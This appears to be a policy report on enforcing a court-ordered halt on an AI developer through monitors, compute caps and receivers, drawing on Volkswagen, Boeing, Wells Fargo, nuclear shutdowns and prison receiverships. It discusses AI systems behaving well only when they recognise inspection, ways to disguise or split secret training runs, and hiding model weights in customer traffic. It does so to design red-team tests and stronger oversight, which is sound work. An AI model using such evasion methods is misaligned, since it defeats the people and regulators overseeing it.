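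Some of this account depends on a former employee in a dispute with the company, and the exact wording of the recommendation is still secret, but the June 2010 memo is Siemens's own document. It is unclear how much Waigel knew. Liu emailed him in November 2010 about dealers who had escaped the normal controls, and neither Waigel nor Siemens has explained what happened to the message.

A monitor at a halted AI developer should avoid recommending a review when the order requires a result. If the monitor tells the company to review how it registers computing jobs, the company can do the review and then exempt every job labelled "evaluation". The monitor should instead hold the company to the order's ban on unregistered jobs and check any category the company has exempted especially closely.

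### Volkswagen's certificate and the road test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the higher emissions outside the test by driving two of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted using the software to regulators in September 2015.

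In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and accepted a consent decree in a civil case. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, was both the prosecutors' monitor under the plea and the compliance auditor under the decree. His reports as monitor were confidential, but the decree required public versions of his annual reports as auditor, so the public learned far more about his work than about Waigel's.

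In the first of these reports, in August 2018, Thompson disclosed that he disagreed with some of Volkswagen's decisions to withhold or black out documents. Volkswagen had cited privacy law and the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. It was entitled to protect real legal advice, but a company's lawyers often conduct the most thorough investigation of what went wrong, so this protection can cover the documents a monitor most needs.

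The monitorship ran 90 days beyond its planned three years. In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen had reasonably designed and implemented a programme to prevent and detect fraud and violations of environmental law.

That was a judgement about the company's procedures. Someone still had to measure the cars' exhaust to find out whether they were clean, and the decree separately required an outside contractor to test newer models on the road. A halt monitor needs to check both the developer's procedures and its systems, but checking the systems matters more. Like the cars, those systems could behave well whenever they recognised an inspection, so the monitor should test the copies of a model that are serving customers or doing internal work, as well as any copy the company supplies for testing.

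### HSBC's unfinished reforms

HSBC, the British bank, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012 and paid about $1.9 billion in penalties. It had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its American business and had broken US sanctions. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, became the bank's monitor.

Cherkasky's 2015 report was about 1,000 pages long. Prosecutors publicly filed only a short summary, which criticised the pace of reform and described American managers resisting criticism from the bank's own auditors. The full report stayed sealed after the 2017 appeal ruling described earlier.

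In February 2017 HSBC told investors that its monitor, Cherkasky, had significant concerns about the pace of its progress, had found instances of potential financial crime, and had not certified that the bank was carrying out the required reforms. That December the deferred prosecution agreement expired on schedule, and prosecutors moved to dismiss the charges. HSBC said it had met all its commitments. The bank may have improved quickly in the agreement's last ten months, but the monitor's reports were sealed, so outsiders could not compare his findings with the prosecutors' decision.

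In January 2018, weeks after its first deferred prosecution agreement ended, HSBC signed another and agreed to pay $101.5 million because its traders had misused clients' confidential information about large currency trades in 2010 and 2011. Those trades took place before Cherkasky arrived, but a database that counts violations by the date of the penalty would wrongly record a new offence just after the monitorship.

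For a halt, the timing at HSBC is the more important problem, because an order that expires on a fixed date can end while its monitor still has serious doubts. A judge could avoid this by requiring the monitor's certificate before the halt ends and holding a public hearing if the monitor refuses.

### Boeing without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the plane's flight-control software. It filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement the same day.

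The agreement didn't require an independent monitor. Prosecutors thought one was unnecessary, partly because they found that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't facilitated it. Boeing would instead report on its own progress every year and meet prosecutors at least quarterly.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight over Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The blowout happened two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, as the families' lawyer notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The aviation regulator soon capped production of the 737 Max, while prosecutors took another four months to decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement.

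On 14 May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached its agreement with the Department of Justice. The department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, gives the reason as Boeing's failure to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing said it had honoured the agreement.

A monitor might not have prevented the accident, because the agreement dealt with fraud and the missing bolts were a manufacturing failure. But a monitor would have tested the compliance programme directly and might well have reported its faults long before May 2024.

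The declared breach allowed prosecutors to take Boeing to trial, but they never did. They negotiated a guilty plea that included a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024 and then set a trial for June 2025. In late May, prosecutors instead signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, and they asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

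O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, he warned that the agreement would not ensure the safety of the flying public, but said a judge couldn't refuse to drop a charge merely because he disagreed with the government.

Some of the victims' families appealed, but lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), found that the department had adequately consulted the families about the new agreement. It also held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from it.

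The same court had told the families in 2023 that it was too early to challenge the 2021 agreement, but by 2026 it was too late. In April they asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling let corporate defendants exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

Boeing's case suggests that a halt order should set its own penalties for a breach. A judge should be able to impose them even if prosecutors are unwilling to revive an old charge.

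### How breaches come to light

The cases below are well known but not representative. They give a rough idea of who discovers problems at companies that have settled, and what happens next.

| Company | How the problem came to light | Time from the settlement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers Squibb, drugs | The monitor uncovered a separate antitrust problem | About 1 year | The chief executive lost his job; the company pleaded guilty to making false statements |
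| Standard Chartered, banking | A monitor found that software was missing suspicious payments | About 2 years | A $300 million fine from New York's regulator |
| Ericsson, telecoms | Prosecutors found that the company had withheld information; journalists later published leaked files | About 2 years | A guilty plea, a $206 million fine and an extra year with the monitor |
| Boeing | Prosecutors reviewed its compliance after the panel blew off | More than 3 years | A non-prosecution agreement |
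| Siemens, China | An employee complained internally and later sued | About 4 years to the lawsuit | No known US charge over the resellers |

Monitors made the two fastest discoveries, which is encouraging. The monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb was unusually powerful. According to Gallo and colleagues, the company's 2005 agreement let him require any steps he believed necessary for it to comply, and the Justice Department saw his quarterly reports before senior managers did. But even a discovery that took only a year would be far too slow for a halt.

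The table also leaves out undiscovered breaches. The department's figures suggest that many companies reoffend. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. About 21% of the companies in Gallo and colleagues' sample had an earlier violation of the same type.

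These figures show that signing an agreement doesn't make a company safe to leave unsupervised. They don't prove that settlements fail, since a bank with 200,000 employees will probably break some law again however hard it tries, and prosecutors look more closely at companies they already know.

Companies reoffend more often than they are seriously punished. Prosecutors seldom revive a charge, as GAO's earlier count also suggested, and have usually preferred to extend an agreement or negotiate a new one. That is partly why Ericsson's guilty plea in 2023 attracted attention. A developer deciding whether to risk a secret run would know that serious punishment is rare.

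### Planting a forbidden job

A halt monitor can test whether its inspectors detect cheating by having an outside team try it. The judge could authorise a small team to start unregistered computing jobs on the company's chips, disguised as customer traffic, without warning the inspectors or most of the company's staff. The jobs could train small, harmless models, which the team would delete afterwards. The monitor would then learn how many of the jobs the inspectors caught and how quickly.

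This would replace one of the weakest numbers in the earlier inspection plan. Nine inspections in 44 days were enough only on the guess that each had a 30% chance of spotting a hidden run. Suppose the outside team plants 20 jobs and gives the inspectors one chance to find each. If they find six, their success rate is 30%, but with so few jobs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. At 12%, nine inspections would miss the run about a third of the time:

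0.88<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.32.

The monitor would need 24 inspections in the same 44 days, more than one every two days, to be 95% sure of catching it. Planting more jobs would narrow the range.

The planted jobs would also test the staff. If an engineer notices a strange job and reports it to the monitor, that is much better evidence of obedience than a signed policy. If several engineers notice and none of them reports it, the monitor has reason to doubt that the company is obeying.

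The tests would probably make the monitor look more effective than it is, because an outside team won't know the company's systems as well as the people who built them. Recent employees of the developer could help design ways to disguise a run. The team should also try different methods, such as splitting a run into pieces or hiding it among safety experiments, since inspectors who catch one may miss another.

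The monitor could put the results in a monthly certificate that a judge can use. The monitor would state how much of the company's computing the team had accounted for, how many planted jobs the team had caught, and which requests for access the company had refused, instead of describing the programme as reasonably designed. If the team accounted for 99% of the example developer's computing over 30 days, the unexplained 1% would be about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A judge could then conclude that nobody had completed a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that month, but couldn't rule out further training of an existing model.

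## Freezing a company's activity while its owners stay in charge

A monitor's job is much easier when the order limits something that outsiders can count. American regulators have frozen part of a large company's business several times, for a year or more, while its owners stayed in charge. These cases are the closest precedents for halting an AI developer without taking it over.

| Company | Limit | Start | What ended or loosened it |
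|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, a bank | Total assets of about $1.95 trillion | February 2018 | The Federal Reserve removed it in May 2025, after outside reviews |
| TD Bank's two US banks | Total assets of $434 billion | October 2024 | Nothing yet; TD expects to finish its repairs in 2027 |
| Boeing | 38 737 MAX aircraft a month | January 2024 | The regulator allowed 42 in October 2025 and backed 47 in May 2026 |
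| Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant | No running reactors | March 1987 | The regulator let the first reactor restart in April 1989 |
| Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant | No running reactor | February 2002 | The regulator approved a restart in March 2004 |

### Wells Fargo's seven-year cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. More scandals followed, and on 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans. It also agreed to replace four directors that year, according to the Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

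The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's average assets over the latest two quarters, calculated from a report the bank already filed. The order used an average because a bank can't fully control how much its customers deposit or borrow in a given week. On 31 March 2020, as the pandemic began, Wells Fargo had about $1.98 trillion in assets, which was over the limit, but its average was still within it.

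Averaging a developer's activity over several months would be a mistake in a halt order. A bank that grows too large for a month can sell some loans and do no lasting harm, but a developer could train a forbidden model in one month, leave its chips idle for the next five, and still have the model.

Under the order, which didn't create a resident monitor, the San Francisco Fed approved the bank's repair plans and the outside experts who reviewed the results. It also received a written progress report from the bank's directors every quarter and could add restrictions if progress was poor. Exceeding the cap would also have violated a cease-and-desist order, for which banking law allows daily fines.

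The Fed made one notable exception to the cap. In April 2020 the government was using banks to deliver emergency loans to small businesses, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before it reached the cap. The Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count loans made under two emergency programmes, but required the bank to give up the benefits of those loans to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits. Exceptions in a halt order could work the same way. If a developer may train a model for safety research or a public emergency, it shouldn't profit from that model, because the profit would give it a reason to stretch the exception.

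Wells Fargo executives expected the Fed's asset cap to last about a year, but it lasted more than seven. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) describes how the bank kept finding new problems, including a branch closet full of unopened deposit bags. Fortune reports that the repair plan drawn up under Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, ran to 3,162 pages and 6,000 tasks. The bank and the Fed also spent months agreeing on what the order meant by "adopt and implement". An order halting an AI developer's work should define its conditions for release much more carefully, since the developer and its monitor could argue for just as long about what counts as adequate control of AI agents.

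Levitt reports an estimate that the cap cost the bank about $36 billion in profits over seven years. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals, which may be generous for a bank in such poor shape. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that other large banks' assets rose by between 18.5% and 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely changed.

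Such a freeze partly answers Werle's worry that prosecutors can't credibly threaten a very large company. Regulators may be afraid to impose a $36 billion fine all at once, but a cap can cost a company that much over time without bankrupting it. The threat of a cap also affected other banks. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer in October 2024 to a question about a secret asset cap, the bank's shares fell 5% before she could deny it.

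The Fed removed the cap on 30 May 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025), the bank had met the conditions in the 2018 order. Bloomberg had reported the previous September, before the election, that the bank had submitted an outside review of its controls, one of the last major pieces of work. This suggests that the removal was not simply a result of the new administration's general loosening of regulation. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026. By then the bank's assets had grown 11% in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap*, so the cap had probably been limiting its growth until it was removed.

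### TD Bank's shrinking allowance

TD, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges over its failure to stop money laundering in the United States, and agreed to pay more than $3 billion. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their level on 30 September 2024. TD Bank Group (2024) told investors that this was $434 billion and that the cap didn't cover its Canadian business or its securities firm.

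TD's cap also uses a two-quarter average, but it counts assets only on the last day of each quarter. A bank can shrink for a few days around that date and then grow again, so this measure is easier to game than Wells Fargo's, which averages balances through each quarter. A monitor who counted a developer's training jobs only on the last day of the month would have the same problem.

The order goes further than Wells Fargo's in penalizing delay. If TD misses its deadline for fixing its controls, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of failure. If TD were at the cap, the first cut would be at most about $30 billion, and the first two would total at most about $59 billion. For each cut, TD would have 30 days to propose a plan and 60 days to carry it out once the OCC accepted it. The OCC can also suspend the cap temporarily in "unusual circumstances".

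Two other terms would be useful in a halt order. At least 30 days before TD pays a dividend or buys back shares, its directors must certify that the bank is spending enough on repairs. TD also needs the OCC's permission to open a branch. Before a halted developer paid its shareholders or sold new shares, its directors could similarly certify that the monitor had everything it had asked for.

TD responded by shrinking well below the limit. By August 2025 its US assets were down to $386 billion, according to North Shore News. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* explains that selling some loans made room for loans the bank wanted more, such as credit cards and lending to medium-sized companies. TD expected to lose about $1.5 billion on the changes. In early 2018, Wells Fargo had similarly pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions (*Wells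 Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*).

Both banks stayed within their caps and used the capacity they were allowed for whatever they valued most. An AI developer would do the same. If a halt order limited only the company's total computing, managers could give free users a slower service and researchers the spare chips. The order therefore needs a separate, much lower limit on research computing, and if service to customers suddenly gets worse, the monitor should ask why.

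American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* confirms that the cap was still in force in May 2026, when the bank expected to spend $500 million on repairs that year. It spent $561 million, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it* (2026), and it expects to finish its managers' part of the work in 2027. The OCC must then agree that the repairs are adequate. The cap makes delay expensive for TD, and a monitor examines the repairs. A halt on an AI developer's activity would also benefit from having a separate monitor to examine the repairs.

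### Boeing's production limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) froze the production rate of Boeing's 737 MAX less than three weeks after a panel blew off one in flight in January 2024. The FAA (2024) said it would not approve any increase until Boeing had resolved its quality problems, and promised more inspectors in the factories. It didn't name a number, but the limit in practice was 38 aircraft a month. Boeing's schedule for suppliers had called for 42 a month in February 2024 and more than 57 by October 2025.

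The FAA could check whether Boeing was keeping to the limit without relying on Boeing's own count. A new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it, and the FAA itself had been issuing those certificates for the 737 MAX since 2019, after the second fatal crash. If Boeing had built extra planes, it would have paid for the parts and labour but been unable to sell the planes until the FAA certified them.

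For most of 2024, though, the limit barely tested whether Boeing would obey it, because the company couldn't reach it anyway. Boeing made far fewer than the 38 a month it was allowed, as Fortune (2025) notes, partly because it slowed down to fix its factories and partly because its machinists went on strike.

The FAA loosened the freeze in steps. It raised the limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, and backed a move to 47 in May 2026. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) credits the move to 47 to a successful final review with the agency. Raising the limit in small steps let the FAA freeze it again if quality fell. A judge could similarly permit an AI developer one slightly larger training run, then wait for the results before deciding on the next.

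The FAA also tested whether it could trust Boeing again. From 29 September 2025, the two issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). After about eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson (2026)).

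A halt monitor could use this method near the end of a halt by letting the company approve some of its own computing jobs and checking them afterwards. Once the company has described a job, the monitor should decide at random which of them will approve it. If they took charge in alternate weeks, managers could save doubtful jobs for the company's weeks.

### Nuclear inspectors and two closed plants

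The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the next year. Most plants now have two resident inspectors, who have offices on site, walk through the control room, read the operators' logs and watch maintenance work. The plant's owner must let them go wherever its own staff can, and its employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can't operate the reactor, and they rely on the NRC to order it shut.

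The rule against warnings would be useful at an AI developer, where a single message could give staff time to stop a job and rename it. The rule would also need to cover the monitor's access to files, so that the company's software didn't alert a project's managers whenever an inspector opened the project's records.

In March 1987 a tip led the NRC to discover that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room, particularly on the night shift. This had gone on for at least five months, even though the plant had resident inspectors. On 31 March the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, to shut the one reactor that was running. The other was already shut for refuelling and had to stay shut.

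The company kept the plant but needed the NRC's approval to restart it. Its first attempt at reform was unconvincing. In January 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a safety body funded by the industry, told the company's directors that senior management was part of the problem, and the chief executive and the president both left within months. That August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million and, unusually, fined individual operators too. It let the first reactor restart in April 1989 and the second later that year. The owners had a strong incentive to restart quickly, since they were paying for a plant that earned nothing and buying electricity from elsewhere.

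Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, missed a much more dangerous problem. Acid in leaking cooling water had been eating through the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years. Rust and dried acid clogged air filters so quickly that workers at times had to replace them every day or two. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but didn't understand what they meant. In autumn 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year for an inspection, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded them to wait until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a football, where less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

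The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had strongly influenced the delay, but the agency's chairman disputed that finding. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. It paid a $5.45 million fine in 2005 and $28 million in 2006 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

The shutdown held for two years, although it initially rested on a letter that recorded what FirstEnergy had agreed to do and barred a restart without the NRC's approval. FirstEnergy replaced the reactor's lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. A special NRC panel supervised this and the other repairs, and eventually changes to the plant's management and emergency equipment. The company could still do maintenance and testing during the shutdown. In 2003 it used pumps to heat and pressurise the cooling water and check for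 leaks, without starting a nuclear reaction. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, by which time the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity.

Anyone could tell that these reactors were off, because a running reactor supplies the grid with hundreds of megawatts and the NRC publishes every reactor's power level each day. Sleeping operators and a corroding lid were much harder to find, even for inspectors who worked at the plant. An AI developer's compliance with a halt is similarly hard to check, because a data centre can look the same from outside whether or not someone is training a model.

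### What an AI developer could hide

All five freezes held, so they can't show by themselves what makes a freeze fail. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of civilian drug research. The treaty didn't provide for routine inspections, and the laboratories could plausibly have been making vaccines. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. Like AI research, the work needed skilled people and ordinary-looking equipment, and it produced nothing that an outsider could easily count.

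Outsiders would have known if any of the companies in this section had broken its freeze, because a loan has a borrower, a plane has a buyer, and a grid operator measures the electricity a reactor supplies. An AI developer can train a model on its own chips without involving a customer or supplier who would notice. A regulator could cap the number of chips, which is the nearest equivalent to a bank's assets, and could check deliveries, invoices and server rooms fairly easily. The cap would probably hold, but it wouldn't halt any activity at a developer that already owned 100,000 chips.

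Small experiments are even harder to freeze. Researchers can test ideas for better training methods on a few chips each and combine them after the limit ends, whereas Boeing can't build an aircraft in pieces across ten garages and assemble it later. A monitor can slow these experiments but shouldn't certify that they have stopped.

The weights can also leave the building, after which meters on the company's own chips are useless. A bank can't secretly copy its assets, and nobody can email a reactor. The developer in the earlier example sends customers 5 trillion tokens a day, which at about four bytes per token is 20 terabytes. Someone who hid a two-terabyte copy of the weights in that traffic over 90 days would add only

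2 ÷ (20 × 90) ≈ 0.1%

to it, and a network meter would almost certainly miss an increase that small. The monitor would have to control which machines can read the weights and check what those machines send out, which is a much harder job than counting aircraft. Even that wouldn't help with a copy that someone had made before the halt began.

### Reports that already exist

The Fed could use total assets as its measure for Wells Fargo because the bank had reported them every quarter for years. Accountants had audited those reports, and the Fed could compare the new figures with the old ones. AI developers file no similar reports on their computing, and METR found that some of them track their own internal use poorly, which suggests that they couldn't produce such reports quickly.

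A legislature could fix this at little expense before any halt by requiring large developers to report each week how much computing went to training, research and customers, and have an outside accountant check a sample. The reports wouldn't restrict anyone, so companies would have less reason to fight them than a licensing requirement. If a halt came later, the monitor would have a year or two of normal figures for comparison. Companies might still misreport in advance to hide future research, but they would have to do so for a long time without knowing whether a halt would ever happen.

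### Consent to restart

Restarting a nuclear reactor takes many people and several days, with inspectors present in the control room, while a single engineer can start a training job by typing a command. Requiring permission to resume is therefore a much weaker restriction on an AI developer unless the monitor can also make restarting physically difficult.

Part of the fleet could be monitored more like a reactor. If a halt left 30,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips idle, technicians could disconnect them and the monitor could put numbered seals on the racks, so that any attempt to use them would leave visible evidence. But the other 70,000 would still be serving customers. If the company could hide 5% of their work, the hidden work would pass a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 83 days, compared with 58 days if all 100,000 chips were running. The extra 25 days would be useful, especially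 if the judge is slow.

Granting permission also requires a test. Regulators knew roughly what a sound bank or an intact reactor lid looked like, even if they argued over the details, but nobody has an agreed test of whether a developer can safely train a more capable model. Judges could start with things that are easier to check, such as whether the company's monitoring catches planted jobs and whether its agents stay inside their test environments. The company could demonstrate both on its existing models, much as FirstEnergy tested Davis-Besse with its replacement lid without starting the reactor. Passing wouldn't prove that a stronger model would be safe, but the tests would give managers a definite goal.

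### Owners who want the freeze to end

Wells Fargo had little to gain from cheating. Banks typically earn about 1% a year on their assets, so hiding $10 billion of extra assets would have brought in around $100 million a year. If the Fed had caught the bank and kept the cap for one more year, the bank would have lost about $5 billion. Cheating would have been worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below 2%:

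$100 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.02.

The numbers for an AI developer could be different. Suppose a halt costs its owners $5 billion a year, and a secret model would be worth $20 billion to them when the halt ends, because it would let the company catch up with its rivals. If the judge punished a breach by adding one year to the halt, the owners wouldn't be deterred even if they were certain to be caught. Adding five years would cost them $25 billion, but to deter them the monitor would still need an 80% chance of catching the training run. The judge should therefore require the company to destroy any forbidden model and everything derived from it, which removes most of the gain if the monitor finds it. Personal penalties for executives would help too, since shareholders can't serve an executive's prison sentence.

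Rivals make the problem worse. Wells Fargo fell behind other banks for seven years but was still one of the largest in the country when the cap ended, because mortgages changed little between 2018 and 2025. An AI model is out of date within months. If competitors continued their work, a developer under a two-year halt could lose many of its customers and its best researchers. At first, its owners would badly want the halt lifted and would cooperate if they thought it would help. After a year, they might conclude that the company would be worth little by the time the judge released it, and that a secret training run offered them a better chance than another year of compliance.

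## Deciding when to replace the monitor with a receiver

If a company's managers have decided that a secret training run is worth the risk, a judge can fine them, jail them or put a receiver in charge of the company. Judges rarely appoint receivers and usually take a long time to do it. Receivers haven't always done much better than the monitors before them.

### What a judge has to find

In 2005 a federal court in California listed seven questions to consider before appointing a receiver over a public institution. Swain (2025), in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, applied the list to New York City's jails:

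- Are people suffering grave harm, or in immediate danger of it?
- Have less extreme measures failed, or would they be futile?
- Would insisting on obedience to the existing orders lead only to confrontation and delay?
- Does the institution lack leaders who could turn it around in a reasonable time?
- Has it acted in bad faith?
- Is it wasting resources?
- Would a receiver probably be a fairly quick and efficient remedy?

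The first two questions matter most. A judge doesn't have to find bad faith, and Swain declined to decide whether the city had shown any. For private companies, judges tend to ask whether managers have committed fraud, whether assets are about to disappear, and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

This test is hard to apply to a halted AI developer. The harm from a forbidden training run may come months later, if at all, so a judge asked to appoint a receiver might see no immediate danger. The judge who issues the halt order could deal with this at the start by finding, on the evidence, that unauthorised training is itself a grave and immediate danger.

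The second question is harder. Swain rejected fines because taxpayers would pay them, and because the city was already paying people injured in its jails ($37.2 million in fiscal year 2022 alone). She thought jailing officials would do little to fix the jails. Neither objection applies to an AI developer, whose shareholders would pay the fines and whose executives could end a training run the same day. A judge would therefore have good reason to try fines and jail first. But the test also lets a judge skip measures that would be futile, so if one completed run could defeat the halt, the judge wouldn't have to wait for a second run before appointing a receiver.

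### Rikers Island after ten years of monitoring

The case over Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex, was the sixth class action about guards' violence in the city's jails. The city settled it in October 2015 with a consent decree and a monitor, Steve Martin. By May 2025, Martin's team had filed more than 50 public reports and made over 700 recommendations. Judge Swain issued four further orders between 2020 and 2022, all with the city's agreement, but the city failed to carry out much of what it had agreed to.

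In November 2023, the jails department opened a new housing unit without consulting Martin, who learned about it from an anonymous source the next day. The department closed the unit within 24 hours of opening it. Swain held the department in contempt over the episode but later found that it had corrected the problem.

The same month, prisoners' lawyers and the federal government asked for a much broader contempt ruling and a receiver. Swain granted the contempt request in November 2024, finding the city in contempt of 18 provisions. Guards were using force more often than in 2015, when the city had agreed that the rate was already high enough to violate prisoners' rights.

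The city proposed giving its own jails commissioner extra powers and protecting her from dismissal by the mayor. It supported this with a statement from Gary Raney, who held a similar post in Miami's jails and whom the department had hired as a consultant that spring. The prisoners' lawyers had used an earlier statement from Raney, in which he said Miami had needed an independent director. Swain wanted an outsider because the commissioner would still report to the mayor on other matters, and a mayor can influence an official without being able to dismiss her. For the same reason, a judge should reject a halted AI developer's offer to promote its own head of safety.

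In May 2025 Swain ordered the appointment of a "remediation manager", who has a receiver's powers over the areas where the city was in contempt. The manager can change policies, discipline and move staff, buy equipment and ask the judge to waive laws that get in the way. The commissioner runs everything else. In *Judge details sweeping powers of receiver set to run Rikers*, Kaye (2025) reports that Swain rejected dozens of the city's objections that December, and that the manager could displace the mayor and commissioner for most of a decade; Swain's target for compliance is three years.

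She appointed Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons, in late January 2026. A reform-minded commissioner, Stanley Richards, took over the department a few weeks later, and Martin reported better cooperation. Then, on 1 September, Richards's chief of staff sent senior staff a list of instructions. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that these included not sharing any idea or work with Deml, Martin or City Hall until Richards had been briefed, and sending a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with the court's teams.

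Martin again found out from an anonymous tip. The chief of staff had suspended the note-taking rule within a day, after a colleague warned that it would look bad if Martin's team heard about it. Swain reminded the department that both teams had a right to speak to staff directly, and Richards promised to address the problem. Around the start of October, Martin reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis" (Kost, 2026, *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board*).

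Eight months is too short to judge Deml's work, particularly after ten years of failure. But the September instructions show that a receiver may still have to depend on people who answer to someone else. Deml formally had unlimited access, yet the department's leaders tried to control what he heard. A receiver at an AI developer would need the same protected channel for informants that a monitor needs.

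### California's two prison health systems

California's prisons offer an unusual comparison. Federal judges put medical care under a receiver early but left mental health care for 30 years under a special master, whose role was much like a monitor's. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, writes in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that the special master could only report staff shortages and recommend remedies, whereas a receiver can hire people, set budgets and change policies.

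| | Medical care | Mental health care |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit began | 2001 | 1990 |
| Special master | None | 1995 to 2025 |
| Receiver | Since 2006 | Since September 2025 |
| Annual spending | $3.1 billion in 2025–26 | $746 million proposed for 2026–27 |
| Position in 2026 | Receiver has handed back most prisons | Receiver expects to need five to seven years |

The main difficulty in mental health was hiring. The court wanted the state to fill 90% of the posts in each of five occupations, and from April 2023 fines accrued whenever it fell short. Judge Kimberly Mueller held officials in contempt in June 2024, and the court eventually collected $155 million, but the state still didn't fill the posts. Prisoners' lawyers, citing the prison system's analysis, said understaffing had led to inadequate care for more than a quarter of the 30 patients who killed themselves in 2023. California replied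 that progress "has been slow at times but it has not stalled", as KFF Health News reported.

Mueller concluded in July 2024 that a receiver was "the only way to achieve full compliance", according to KQED's *Court weighing takeover of mental health care in California prisons*. Finding one took months. Los Angeles Times' *Colette Peters tapped to fix California prison mental health care* (2025) reports that three candidates passed up the job before Mueller chose Peters, a former head of the federal prison system. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in March 2025, and Peters took control that September.

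Peters started by rebuilding much of the oversight that already existed. The special master resigned in October, and Peters interviewed the special master's team and hired ten of its experts. *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (Office of the Receiver, 2026) puts the office's spending for its first four months at about $1 million and states that the number of prisons using emergency plans to cope with short staffing fell from seven to three. The drop is encouraging, but it is the receiver's own early figure, and a prison can stop using an emergency plan without giving patients good care.

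Kelso (2026), in *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, states that by June 2026, after two decades of the medical receivership, the receiver had handed medical care at 31 prisons back to the state (three have since closed) and still controlled it at three. In the period the report covers, the state's inspector general published final ratings for four prisons and found care adequate at two and inadequate at two. The receiver had handed back one of the two rated inadequate, a large medical prison in Stockton, that March, so handing a prison back evidently doesn't mean that its problems are over.

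The state now spends more than twice as much on prison medical care as it did in the receivership's first year, after inflation. Some of the increase was probably necessary, since care had been bad enough to kill people, but a receiver who can spend someone else's money has less reason to economise. In 2012, the judge in the medical case asked for a plan to return control to the state, but the receivership is still running.

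The comparison favours receivers for work that a manager can order directly, such as building clinics and raising salaries, but it doesn't show that receivers finish sooner. It is also rough, because psychiatrists may be harder to recruit to remote prisons than nurses, and mental health patients benefited from some of what the medical receiver built.

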